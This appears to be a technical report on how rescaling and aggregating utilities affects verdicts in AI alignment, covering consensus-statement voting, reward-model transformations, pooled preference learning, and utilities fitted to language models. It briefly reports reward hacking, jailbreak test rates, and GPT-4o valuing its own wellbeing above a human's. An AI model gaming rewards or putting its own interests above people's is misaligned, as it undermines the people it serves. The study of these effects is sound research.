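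This result does not show that the system's verdicts survive rescaling. The published comparison reports participants' ratings but not how often the three functions selected different statements. If they usually selected the same one, the verdicts were robust within this family. If they often selected different ones, the predictions may have been too inaccurate, or the sample too small, for the ratings to differ. Bakker and colleagues suspect that selecting by the average already helps the people who disagree most. The arbitrary constants in the scores may also have contributed, since they can change which person has the lowest score.

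We can apply the complete test to one set of ratings in the paper. Four participants discussed whether to ban smoking in the home and rated statements from several versions of the system.

| Participant | Selected by average | No selection step | Prompted with examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 16 | 14 |

The sorted ratings are 3, 5, 7 and 7 for the first statement, 2, 4, 4 and 6 for the second, and 2, 3, 3 and 6 for the third. At every position in these lists, each statement's rating is at least as high as the next statement's, so applying the same order-preserving rescaling to everyone's ratings gives the same ranking. Participant 3, who wanted a ban, nevertheless preferred the third statement, so stretching that person's ratings alone could put it first.

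### The Habermas Machine replaces scores with ranks

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, introduced a successor called the Habermas Machine. Like its predecessor, it writes candidate statements and predicts each person's score for each one, but it then converts each person's scores into a ranking and combines the rankings with a voting rule. Participants criticize the winning statement, and the system writes new candidates that take the criticisms into account.

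*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes two levels of voting. Predicted rankings first select one of 16 candidate statements. After four such contests, the participants themselves rank the four winners. Both levels use the Schulze method, which counts how many people prefer each statement in every pair. A statement that beats all the others one-on-one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory.

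According to the 2024 paper, its voting rule, the Schulze method, has independence of clones, which prevents very similar statements from splitting the vote. This is a good reason to choose it over some other voting rules, but not to prefer voting to adding scores, because copying one statement doesn't change any other statement's total.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, explains the reason for abandoning sums. The team calls it a "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. They add that people might gain influence over a sum by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option. With ranks, a person can't gain extra weight in this way.

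When we combine ranks, rescaling also can't change the winner. Even if we apply a different increasing function to each person's scores, everyone's ranking stays the same.

But ranks also leave out some information that a common rescaling preserves. Suppose five people have these scores for two statements:

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
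| Y | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 22 |

Ann, Ben and Carla prefer X, so X wins the vote three to two. But Y rank-dominates X, because each of its sorted scores (2, 3, 4, 6, 7) is higher than the corresponding score for X (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The vote discards both how people's welfare levels compare and how much each person gains or loses.

Ranking may not lose much for a reward model trained only on comparisons within each person's ratings, since those comparisons contain no information about how levels differ between people. A developer who wanted to keep that information could train a model on the ratings themselves. People may not all mean the same thing by "strongly disagree", but their ratings are probably some evidence of who is less satisfied. Another drawback of ranking is that whether X or Y wins can depend on which other statements are included.

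The Habermas Machine performed well in experiments with 5,734 participants in total. In one experiment with 75 groups, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. In the first of three main groups of participants, the share of discussion groups that were unanimous about an issue rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent after deliberation. In further tests, the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. But the election includes both the reward model and the voting rule, so we cannot tell from this whether ranks worked better than sums would have.

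The statements did not neglect minority opinions, although majority voting might be expected to. An analysis of the texts estimated that these opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 after the criticisms. The weights describe the position a statement takes, not how satisfied the minority was with it. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system in which AI agents represent the participants, also uses the Schulze method.

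### Estimating inequality aversion from past decisions

Instead of choosing a degree of inequality aversion or avoiding sums, a developer could try to learn a welfare function from people's past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of health officials who had to decide whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing them helped medically vulnerable people but probably hurt students and parents. If we know how each option affected each person, we can ask which welfare function would have led to the officials' choices.

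The paper considers power means. If everyone counts equally, the power mean of positive scores is

M = [(u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

This is the same family that DeepMind used in 2022, with p = 1 − α, but it also allows p above 1, which gives more weight to high scores. A weighted version lets some people count more than others. In one of the paper's examples, the first action gives two people scores of 3 and 0, and the second gives them 1 each. The first action ranks higher by the sum of the scores, but the second ranks higher by the lowest score. The two actions tie when 3^p = 2, so an official who chose the second must have used a p below about 0.63.

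Each choice narrows the possible range of p. Suppose an official chooses an action with scores of 4 and 5 over one with scores of 1 and 9. Then p must be below about 0.74. If the official also chooses scores of 2 and 9 over 4 and 5, p must be above about 0.19. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if we know each person's weight. If we must also learn the weights, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people times its logarithm.

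Officials are not perfectly consistent, so the paper also allows for errors. In one version, the probability that an official chooses action A over action B is found by subtracting B's log power mean from A's, multiplying the difference by a number that measures how consistent the official is, and applying the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but it compares whole actions instead of outcomes for one person.

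If we trust the original welfare scores, the exponent p measures how much priority the official gives to people with low scores. The rescaling u^p is then part of the official's ethics rather than of how welfare is measured, and a tester could consider only the values of p that fit the official's choices.

If we don't trust the scale, however, we cannot use the data to separate the official's ethics from an error in measuring welfare. Suppose an official maximizes total welfare, but the analyst records the square root of each person's true score. Squaring the recorded scores recovers the true ones, so the best fit is p = 2, and the official appears to favor people who are already well off. If the analyst records the squares instead, the best fit is p = 0.5, and the same official appears averse to inequality. Both versions predict every choice equally well. We can't distinguish them by the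 official's mistakes either, because a different consistency factor exactly offsets the change of scale.

The fitted exponent also depends on the scale's zero point. Even with a perfect scale, the exponent would describe how officials made trade-offs, which may not be how they should have made them.

### Giving every stakeholder's utility the same length

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learned a separate utility function for each of 26 people and averaged the results to design a policy for allocating donor hearts. The policy has six objectives: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rate for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients, the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged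 patients, and the distance a heart travels. The researchers scaled each objective from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

Each participant compared pairs of possible results, such as one with more life years and another with more transplants for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm used these comparisons, about 40 per person on average, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each objective. The person's utility for a policy is the sum of its six results, each multiplied by its weight.

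The fitted utilities predicted 75.8 percent of the answers on 10 further comparisons per person. As with the ETHICS model, this accuracy is evidence only for the order of each person's utilities. Their scale comes from the assumption that utility is a weighted sum.

Even with that assumption, the answers determine only the ratios between a person's weights. If Ann doubles all her weights, she still prefers the same policies, but she has twice as much influence on the average. The researchers therefore need to normalize the weights, which they do by scaling each person's six weights so that their squares add up to 1. They note that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1.

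Each method treats people equally in a different sense. If the weights add up to 1, a policy with the best possible result on every objective has a utility of 1 for everyone. If the vector of weights has a length of 1, each person's favorite among all results whose squares add up to 1 has a utility of 1. People who care about several objectives have more influence under the second method. Someone who cares about only one has a weight of 1 on it either way. Someone who cares equally about all six has weights of 0.167 under the first method and 0.408 under the second, which makes every gain or loss 2.45 times as large.

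Suppose Ann cares only about life years, and Ben cares equally about survival on the waiting list and transplants for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients. Compared with the current policy, policy A improves life years by 30 percent of their range and changes nothing else. Policy B improves each of Ben's objectives by 25 percent of its range and doesn't affect life years.

| Normalization | Ann's gain from A | Ben's gain from B | Higher total |
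|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| Weights have length 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| Each person's better policy scores 1, the other 0 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Under the first method, Ben has a weight of 0.5 on each objective, so he gains 0.5 × 0.25 on each. Under the second, each weight is 0.707, because 0.707² + 0.707² = 1. Changing the method only multiplies each person's utilities by a constant, so nobody's preferences change. The third method makes Ann and Ben count equally in this choice, but adding another policy to the list could change their influence.

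The totals also depend on the range set for each objective. The study let life years vary from 5 to 22, so a 30 percent improvement is 5.1 years. If the range had been 5 to 13.5, the same 5.1 years would have been a 60 percent improvement, and Ann's gain would have doubled to 0.60. Policy A would then have had the higher total under both of the first two methods.

If we can multiply each person's utility by any positive number, only a policy that is at least as good for everyone is sure to keep the higher total, just as when we rescale each person's scores separately. But switching between the study's two methods changes one person's influence relative to another's by a factor of at most 2.45. The switch therefore cannot reverse the verdict if the people who prefer a policy gain, in total, more than 2.45 times what everyone else loses.

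The study's main results pass this narrower test. In simulations with 2019 data, its optimized policy had an average utility of 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current US policy and 0.430 for a policy that always gives the heart to the patient with the most life years to gain. Calculated from the study's average weights and the range of each objective, the optimized policy's advantages over the life-years policy total about 0.014 and its disadvantages about 0.003, so the gains to people who prefer it are more than four times the losses to the others. Its lead over the current policy is even safer, because its only disadvantage is that hearts travel farther, and participants gave travel distance an average weight of only 0.04.

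## Chatbot reward models: rescaling before adding, and pooling before fitting

The systems that write consensus statements and allocate donor hearts score every option separately for each person. Chatbot developers usually train one reward model for everybody, or one for each quality they want in a response, such as helpfulness. They add the scores for different qualities, and fitting one model to comparisons from many raters also combines those raters' preferences. Rescaling the quality scores can change how responses rank by their total, but rescaling can't test how the fitting combined the raters' preferences, because there are no separate scores for each rater to rescale.

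### The log-sigmoid rescaling

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ask whether one order-preserving rescaling of a reward is better than the others. The choice matters in reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts a chatbot to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. The average depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Picking the best of several responses by a single reward depends only on the order, so rescaling doesn't change which response is picked.

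Suppose the original chatbot gives response y with probability π₀(y), and u(y) is the rescaled reward. Ideal training produces new probabilities proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(u(y)/γ),

where γ is the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues choose u by asking what the new probabilities should be. They suppose that each response is either good or not, and that we want the original chatbot's responses with only the good ones kept. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y among the good responses is proportional to π₀(y) × P(good | y). If γ is 1, the two expressions match when u(y) = ln P(good | y). Other values of γ make the selection stricter or looser but lead to the same u.

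A response counts as good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. With r(y) as the raw reward and r_ref as the reference response's reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives this probability as σ(r(y) − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function. The rescaled reward is therefore

u(y) = ln σ(r(y) − r_ref).

The function has slope 1 − σ(r(y) − r_ref), which is close to 1 far below the reference, exactly 1/2 at the reference, and close to 0 far above it. The function is strictly increasing and concave, so an extra point of reward counts for less when a response is already good.

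Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another does so 99.9 percent of the time. With raw rewards and γ = 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, training multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the smaller change is safer.

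### Good on every property

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless. If the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response, the chance that the response is both helpful and harmless is the product of the separate chances. The log-sigmoid rewards are the logarithms of the separate chances, so adding them ranks responses by their chance of being both.

The table compares this ranking with the rankings given by summing raw rewards and by summing plain sigmoids, for responses with different chances of beating the reference on each property.

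| Helpful, harmless | Sum of raw rewards | Sum of sigmoids | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 4.39 | 1.80 | 81% |
| 45%, 99% | 4.39 | 1.44 | 45% |
| 60%, 60% | 0.81 | 1.20 | 36% |
| 30%, 99% | 3.75 | 1.29 | 30% |

The top two responses, an example from Wang and colleagues, have the same total raw reward. The log-sigmoid, like every other strictly concave rescaling, ranks the balanced response higher because its lower reward exceeds the other response's. In the bottom two rows, the log-sigmoid ranks the response with 60 and 60 percent higher, while the raw rewards and the plain sigmoids rank the one with 30 and 99 percent higher.

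The sum of sigmoids is the expected number of properties on which a response beats the reference, whether or not the properties are independent. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the sigmoid without the logarithm for a single reward, because the sigmoid's upper limit helps keep training stable.

These sums run over properties, not people, so they don't measure anyone's total welfare. If we applied the log-sigmoid sum to Ann and Ben, it would rank responses by the chance that both prefer them to the reference, which is closer to requiring unanimity than to utilitarianism. A flip also means something different here, because Wang and colleagues rescale in order to change some verdicts. They don't want a response's helpfulness to make up for its harmfulness.

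### An arbitrary constant for each prompt

As with other Bradley–Terry scores, the zero point of these rewards is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Adding 5 to the helpfulness reward of every response to a prompt raises every total by 5, so the ranking by the sum of raw rewards stays the same. But the same shift can change the ranking if any nonlinear rescaling is applied before the rewards are added.

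Of the top two responses in the table, the less balanced one wins if a developer forgets to subtract the reference after the helpfulness rewards have shifted up by 5. Its log-sigmoid total is −0.02, compared with −0.11 for the balanced response. With the reference subtracted, the totals are −0.81 and −0.21, so the balanced response wins. The subtraction works because the reference response answers the same prompt, so its reward contains the same constant, which cancels.

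Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference to training, and using the log-sigmoid with zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than using raw rewards.

Another rescaling did well without a separate reference for each prompt. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) doubled negative harmlessness rewards, replaced each positive one, r, with ln(r + 1), and then added the unchanged helpfulness reward. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained on the plain sum in 75 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 52 percent of helpfulness comparisons. The reward model's zero may have been similar enough across prompts for this to work, although the comparisons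 don't guarantee this. Most of the benefit came from doubling the negative rewards. Removing the logarithm made the chatbot slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

Wang and colleagues used about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, published by the AI company Anthropic. They trained the reward models on half of the data and used the other half to adjust the chatbot. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the original chatbot's rewards, estimated from 64 responses per prompt.

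When the chatbot was trained for one property at a time, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw rewards at every distance from the original chatbot. This held with two separate evaluators, a larger reward model and a general language model. The chatbot trained with the log-sigmoid also relied less on habits that the reward models scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

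When Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness, they counted a response as a success if it beat the original chatbot's median on both. The comparison was fairly demanding, because they tried nine weights for the raw rewards and kept the best. The log-sigmoid sum still succeeded more often, both in reinforcement learning and when they drew up to 191 responses and picked the one with the highest total.

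Picking from a fixed set of responses depends only on the order of the totals, so any improvement must come from flips. But the definition of success favors balanced responses, because a response that is far above the median on one property and just below it on the other counts as a failure. The experiment therefore shows that the log-sigmoid is good at finding responses that do well on both properties, but not that developers should always prefer such responses.

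### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit a reward model as if they all came from one person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores then rank responses by their Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons of every pair equally often, and a model that can give each response any score.

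Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's actual average share of wins. At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering one response's score does not change the loss, so the response's average predicted chance of winning must equal its Borda count. That predicted chance rises with the response's score, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

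The Borda count can disagree with total welfare. Suppose ten raters compare responses x and y, and each always picks the one they value more.

| Raters | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters, each | 5 | 4 |
| Four raters, each | 1 | 9 |
| Total for all ten | 34 | 60 |

In the pooled comparisons, x wins by 6 to 4, so the fitted model gives x a higher score by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. No increasing rescaling of the fitted scores can put y ahead, so the verdict for x passes the rescaling test even though a utilitarian would choose y.

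The test fails to detect this because it rescales rewards that have already been pooled. A pooled reward is a kind of total, and as we saw earlier, rescaling totals instead of individual scores can never produce a flip. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each rater's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, as that rater values them, and then averages the percentiles. With two responses, each rater's favorite gets the same high number and the other gets the same low number. The six raters' 1-point gaps and the four raters' 8-point gaps therefore become equal before they are added. This is an order-preserving rescaling with a different function for each person, which can change nearly any verdict on which people disagree.

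If we had the raters' own values, we could apply the complete test to the utilitarian verdict for y. The verdict would fail, because the fifth- and sixth-lowest values are 4 under y and 5 under x. But only an extreme rescaling would reverse it, since x wins only if a point between 4 and 5 is worth more than 14 times as much as a point elsewhere between 1 and 9. That is an unevenness of 164 percent by the measure we used for the ETHICS scores, compared with 54 percent for the most robust of the five earlier verdicts. The verdict for y is therefore right on almost any plausible scale despite failing the test, while the verdict that passes is wrong by utilitarian standards.

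### How much the example depends on its assumptions

Raters sometimes pick the response they value less. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the values in the table, the six who prefer x choose it only 73 percent of the time, while the four who prefer y almost always choose it. x then wins 44 percent of comparisons, so the fitted model correctly favors y.

Such noise does not always help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a large majority with a mild preference and a minority with a strong one. Suppose seven raters value x 1 point more than y, and three value y 10 points more than x. Total welfare favors y by 23 points, but x wins 51 percent of noisy comparisons. Strengthening the three raters' preference would not change this, because they already choose y nearly every time.

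The result also depends on which other responses the raters see. Suppose our original ten raters, who make no mistakes, also compare a response z, which the six value at 0 and the four value at 5. Then y wins 14 of its 20 comparisons, x wins 12 and z wins 4, so the model now scores y above x, even though no rater has changed their mind about x and y. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, in which adding slightly reworded versions of one answer can change the scores of the others. They discuss a method that gives less weight to responses in crowded groups.

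Many developers replace the raters' judgments on each pair with a majority vote before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes (the Copeland rule). With our ten raters, the majority vote turns a 6-to-4 split into a unanimous preference for x. The loss would keep falling as the gap between x and y grew, as it did for undisputed pairs in the ETHICS data.

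Real reward models also cannot score each response independently, because they use the same parameters for all responses. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues study models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the usual training can rank response b above response a even if every rater prefers a. The sum of the raters' utilities would favor a under any order-preserving rescaling, even with a different function for each rater. A pooled model can therefore give the wrong verdict in a case where rescaling individual scores could never change which response has the higher sum.

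### Pooling helpfulness with harmlessness

Raters can disagree because of their instructions as well as their values. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same Anthropic datasets as Wang and colleagues, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each dataset and one on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a model scores a harmful answer above a safe one.

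| Training data and method | Jailbreak rate (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, standard method | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The model in the last row predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution penalizes responses the two groups of raters would disagree on. This ranking roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard method but lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

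This method is useful when nobody recorded which instructions a rater had. If developers have that information, they can train separate models and choose how to combine them, as Wang and colleagues did. The range can also reveal that raters disagree about x and y, but it does not solve the utilitarian problem, because cautious ranking is a different rule from adding up their welfare.

### What the sign estimator recovers

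Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility if it uses only anonymous comparisons. Suppose we change the ten raters' values so that the six value x at 9 and y at 1, and the four value x at 4 and y at 5. Raters still prefer x by 6 to 4, but x now has the higher total welfare, 70 to 26, whereas y had the higher total before, 60 to 34. The old and new values produce the same comparisons, so any such method must give the same ranking in both cases.

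The sign estimator can succeed by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If some people gain more than average from choosing x over y, equally many gain less than average by the same amount. A majority then chooses x exactly when the average gain is positive, even if individual choices are noisy. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the usual logistic loss with one that counts how often the model's order disagrees with a rater's choice. This loss encourages a match with the majority's choice on each pair, but not with the size of the majority.

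Under this assumption, the sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities but not the distances between them. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, the estimator also recovers the average weights up to a common multiplier. The standard method can fail even when utilities are symmetric, because it gives less weight to people whose choices are more decisive.

Aouad and colleagues tested both methods on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers. The simulated people compared 43,834 pairs of responses. The standard method disagreed with the average utilities on about 12 percent of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8 percent. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. These utilities were not symmetric, so the sign estimator can help even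 when its assumption fails.

However, the "true" utilities came from fitting the logistic formula to each simulated person's choice probabilities. The test therefore measures how well the estimator recovers an average on the logistic scale, and a different scale could give a different average.

The sign estimator would not help with our ten raters. They gain an average of 2.6 points from choosing y over x, but their gains are not symmetric around that average, since six are 3.6 points below it and four are 5.4 points above it. With only two responses, the sign estimator and the standard method both follow the majority, so changing the loss makes no difference. Both would choose x here and in the example with seven mild preferences and three strong ones.

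### Collecting more than one anonymous choice

If comparisons cannot identify the best response, we can ask how bad the chosen one might be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. For our ten raters, distortion is 60/34, or about 1.76. Like other ratios of utilities, it depends on the zero point, so subtracting 1 from every value raises it to 50/24, or about 2.08.

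Halpern and colleagues summarize worst-case distortion when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large and each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. The standard method, without a penalty for changing the chatbot, has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the η/2 bound. It may randomize between responses, choosing the probabilities so that no alternative would beat it in a vote.

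Better data can remove some of the uncertainty. With one comparison per rater, developers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how utilities vary across the population in some models, provided the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proposes an approximate method that uses two judgments per person. But it concludes that to recover the average reward both reliably and without wasting data, developers must train individual reward models, which require more compute and storage.

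Numerical ratings would be a simpler solution if all raters used the scale in the same way. But *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, points out that some raters stretch a 0-to-100 scale while others compress it. If our ten raters reported the values in the table, ordinary regression would recover their averages, 3.4 for x and 6.0 for y. If the six raters multiplied their values by 10 and the four did not, x would have the higher total, 304 to 276.

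Money gives raters a common unit, but developers may still have to decide how much each rater counts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This suits their aim of learning one developer's preferences, but it would be risky for adding welfare across people. If the four raters' preferences were eight times as strong as the six raters' on every pair, dividing would make the gap between x and y the same size for everyone, and x would win again by six to four. If the four cared unusually strongly about this pair alone, some of the difference in gap size would remain.

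## Utilities fitted to language models: exchange rates and a zero point

Developers train reward models on people's choices, but researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices language models themselves make. One project from the Center for AI Safety uses such a utility to work out how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another, and a second uses one to measure which conversations are good or bad for the model. Evidence that these utilities are stable doesn't establish that they are cardinal, and even a cardinal utility may not measure anyone's welfare.

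### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B." They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models always pick the same letter when they have no clear preference.

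They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it assumes that the language model picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the language model picks the better outcome 84 percent of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69 percent of the time.

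The largest language models had fairly consistent preferences. Fewer than 1 percent of the triples sampled from their answers contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences determine a utility function only up to "monotonic transformations", which this report calls order-preserving rescalings. Choice frequencies can narrow down the function further, and the researchers collected better evidence about the size of utility gaps than the ETHICS rankings provide. They repeated each question and concentrated on pairs with similar fitted means, where answers are more likely to split. If the normal distributions are correct, enough of these frequencies determine the means up to a choice of zero and unit.

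But replacing every random draw u with e^u would not change the choice frequencies, because the higher draw would still be higher. The order of the averages could change, though, as in Bond and Lang's log-normal reversals. Suppose x has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while y has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The language model chooses x 57 percent of the time. After we exponentiate the draws, x averages 3.08 and y averages 3.67. The medians keep their order, but the order of the averages depends on a distribution that the researchers assumed.

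### Exchange rates and sums

To compare goods that come in quantities, such as lives saved in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

They then find what amounts of two goods have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's.

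Rescaling does not affect an equality of this kind. If 10 American lives and 1 Japanese life both have utility u, they both have utility f(u) after we apply the same increasing function f to every utility. The language model scores the survival of ten people as a single outcome, as the ETHICS model did with the trolley problem, so we don't rescale and add separate scores for each person.

An order-preserving rescaling can change which plan has the higher total utility, as well as the ratios between utilities. Suppose the utility of saving N people in a town is ln N. Plan A saves 100 people in one town and 1 in another, while plan B saves 20 in each. Adding the two towns' utilities gives 4.61 for A and 5.99 for B. If we replace each utility u with e^u, the totals are 101 for A and 40 for B, so the verdict changes from B to A even though every exchange rate stays the same. The ratio between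 the utilities of saving 100 people and saving 10 also changes, from 2 to 10.

A gap in a Thurstonian fit measures how consistently the language model picks one outcome over the other. The logarithm in GPT-4o's fitted curve may therefore mean only that the model distinguishes 100 lives from 200 about as reliably as it distinguishes 10 from 20. The choices don't establish that it cares less about each additional life.

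The fitted curve can also introduce errors unrelated to rescaling. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in utility. An error of that size at the point where two goods are compared puts the exchange rate off by a factor of 1.6 if the curve's slope a is 0.5, and by a factor of 9.4 if the slope is 0.1, because on a flatter curve the same error in utility corresponds to a larger difference in quantity. The fits for GPT-4o shown in the paper are close, so its errors may well be smaller, but a flat curve can give an unreliable rate even when it fits well.

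Unequal slopes also make any single published exchange rate depend on the quantities at which the researchers compare the goods. If one good has the curve 0.5 ln N + 1 and another has 0.4 ln N + 0.2, then 1 unit of the first is worth 7.4 units of the second, but 100 units are worth about 2,340, or 23.4 each.

Order-preserving rescaling preserves actual ties between utilities, but only approximately preserves exchange rates read off a fitted curve. If we exponentiated all the utilities before fitting logarithmic curves, the curves would fit differently and cross the same utility levels at different quantities.

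### Lotteries as evidence for a scale

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a language model values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A nonlinear rescaling generally breaks this match, as it did with Ann's gamble, so a close match is evidence for one scale over nonlinear rescalings of it.

Some lotteries stated the probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The researchers found each lottery's utility from the language model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the outcomes. The error, or difference between the two, was smaller in more capable models. Other lotteries left the model to infer the probabilities. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates. For these lotteries, the correlation between the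 error and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.676, so accuracy accounts for about 46 percent of the variance in the error.

More capable language models come closer to the expected-utility rule, which gives the cardinal scale some support, although their error may still be large. This result also compares different language models, but a tester needs to compare different scales. A more direct test would rescale a single model's utilities in many ways and check which version best predicts its lottery choices. If a nearly linear rescaling clearly predicted them best, the tester could rule out the logarithms and sigmoids that have flipped our verdicts.

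Lotteries with unstated probabilities are weaker evidence, because different beliefs about the probabilities can make different scales fit. Suppose a party could win with either of two candidates, whose victories have utilities of 1 and 9, and a victory for the party has a utility of 5. The original scale fits if the language model thinks each candidate is equally likely to be the winner if the party wins. The logarithms of the same utilities fit if it gives the candidate with the higher utility a 73 percent chance. Researchers would have to measure the model's beliefs separately to tell the scales apart, and even then the scale might not measure welfare.

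### A zero point for experiences

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, measures what it calls functional wellbeing, meaning behavior that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. It takes no position on whether language models are conscious. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, the researchers had each language model choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping with a medical school acceptance letter and helping to fabricate an insurance claim. They fitted what they call experienced utility to these choices, then compared it with a separate measure, decision utility, and with the model's ratings of its own wellbeing from 1 to 7.

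The paper places a zero point between good and bad experiences. The Center for AI Safety lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for 18 kinds of interaction, including 2.30 for positive personal reflection, 0.70 for debugging and other coding, −0.33 for tedious tasks, and −1.63 for jailbreak attempts.

As with Bradley–Terry scores, comparisons alone cannot locate this zero, so another kind of judgment is needed. One option is to compare an experience with having no experience at all. Another is to compare combinations. If a language model prefers x and y together to y alone, x is good for it, provided the two don't affect each other. If we also assume that the values of separate experiences add up, which already treats the scores as cardinal, the fitted scores determine the zero exactly. For example, if x scores 3, y scores 4 and the combination scores 5, the zero is at 2, because subtracting 2 from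 each score gives 1, 2 and 3, and 1 + 2 = 3.

As a behavioral check, the researchers gave language models a tool for ending the conversation. Models used it more often in very negative conversations, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This supports the claim that some experiences are bad by the model's own standard, although a model might also end abusive conversations because developers trained it to.

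### Counting experiences above zero

The Center compares language models by the AI Wellbeing Index, the share of interactions in a fixed set that do not produce "confidently negative experiences." Its researchers tested 56 models. Among the leading models, Grok 4.20 had the highest functional wellbeing and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest. Smaller models generally scored higher than larger ones from the same family.

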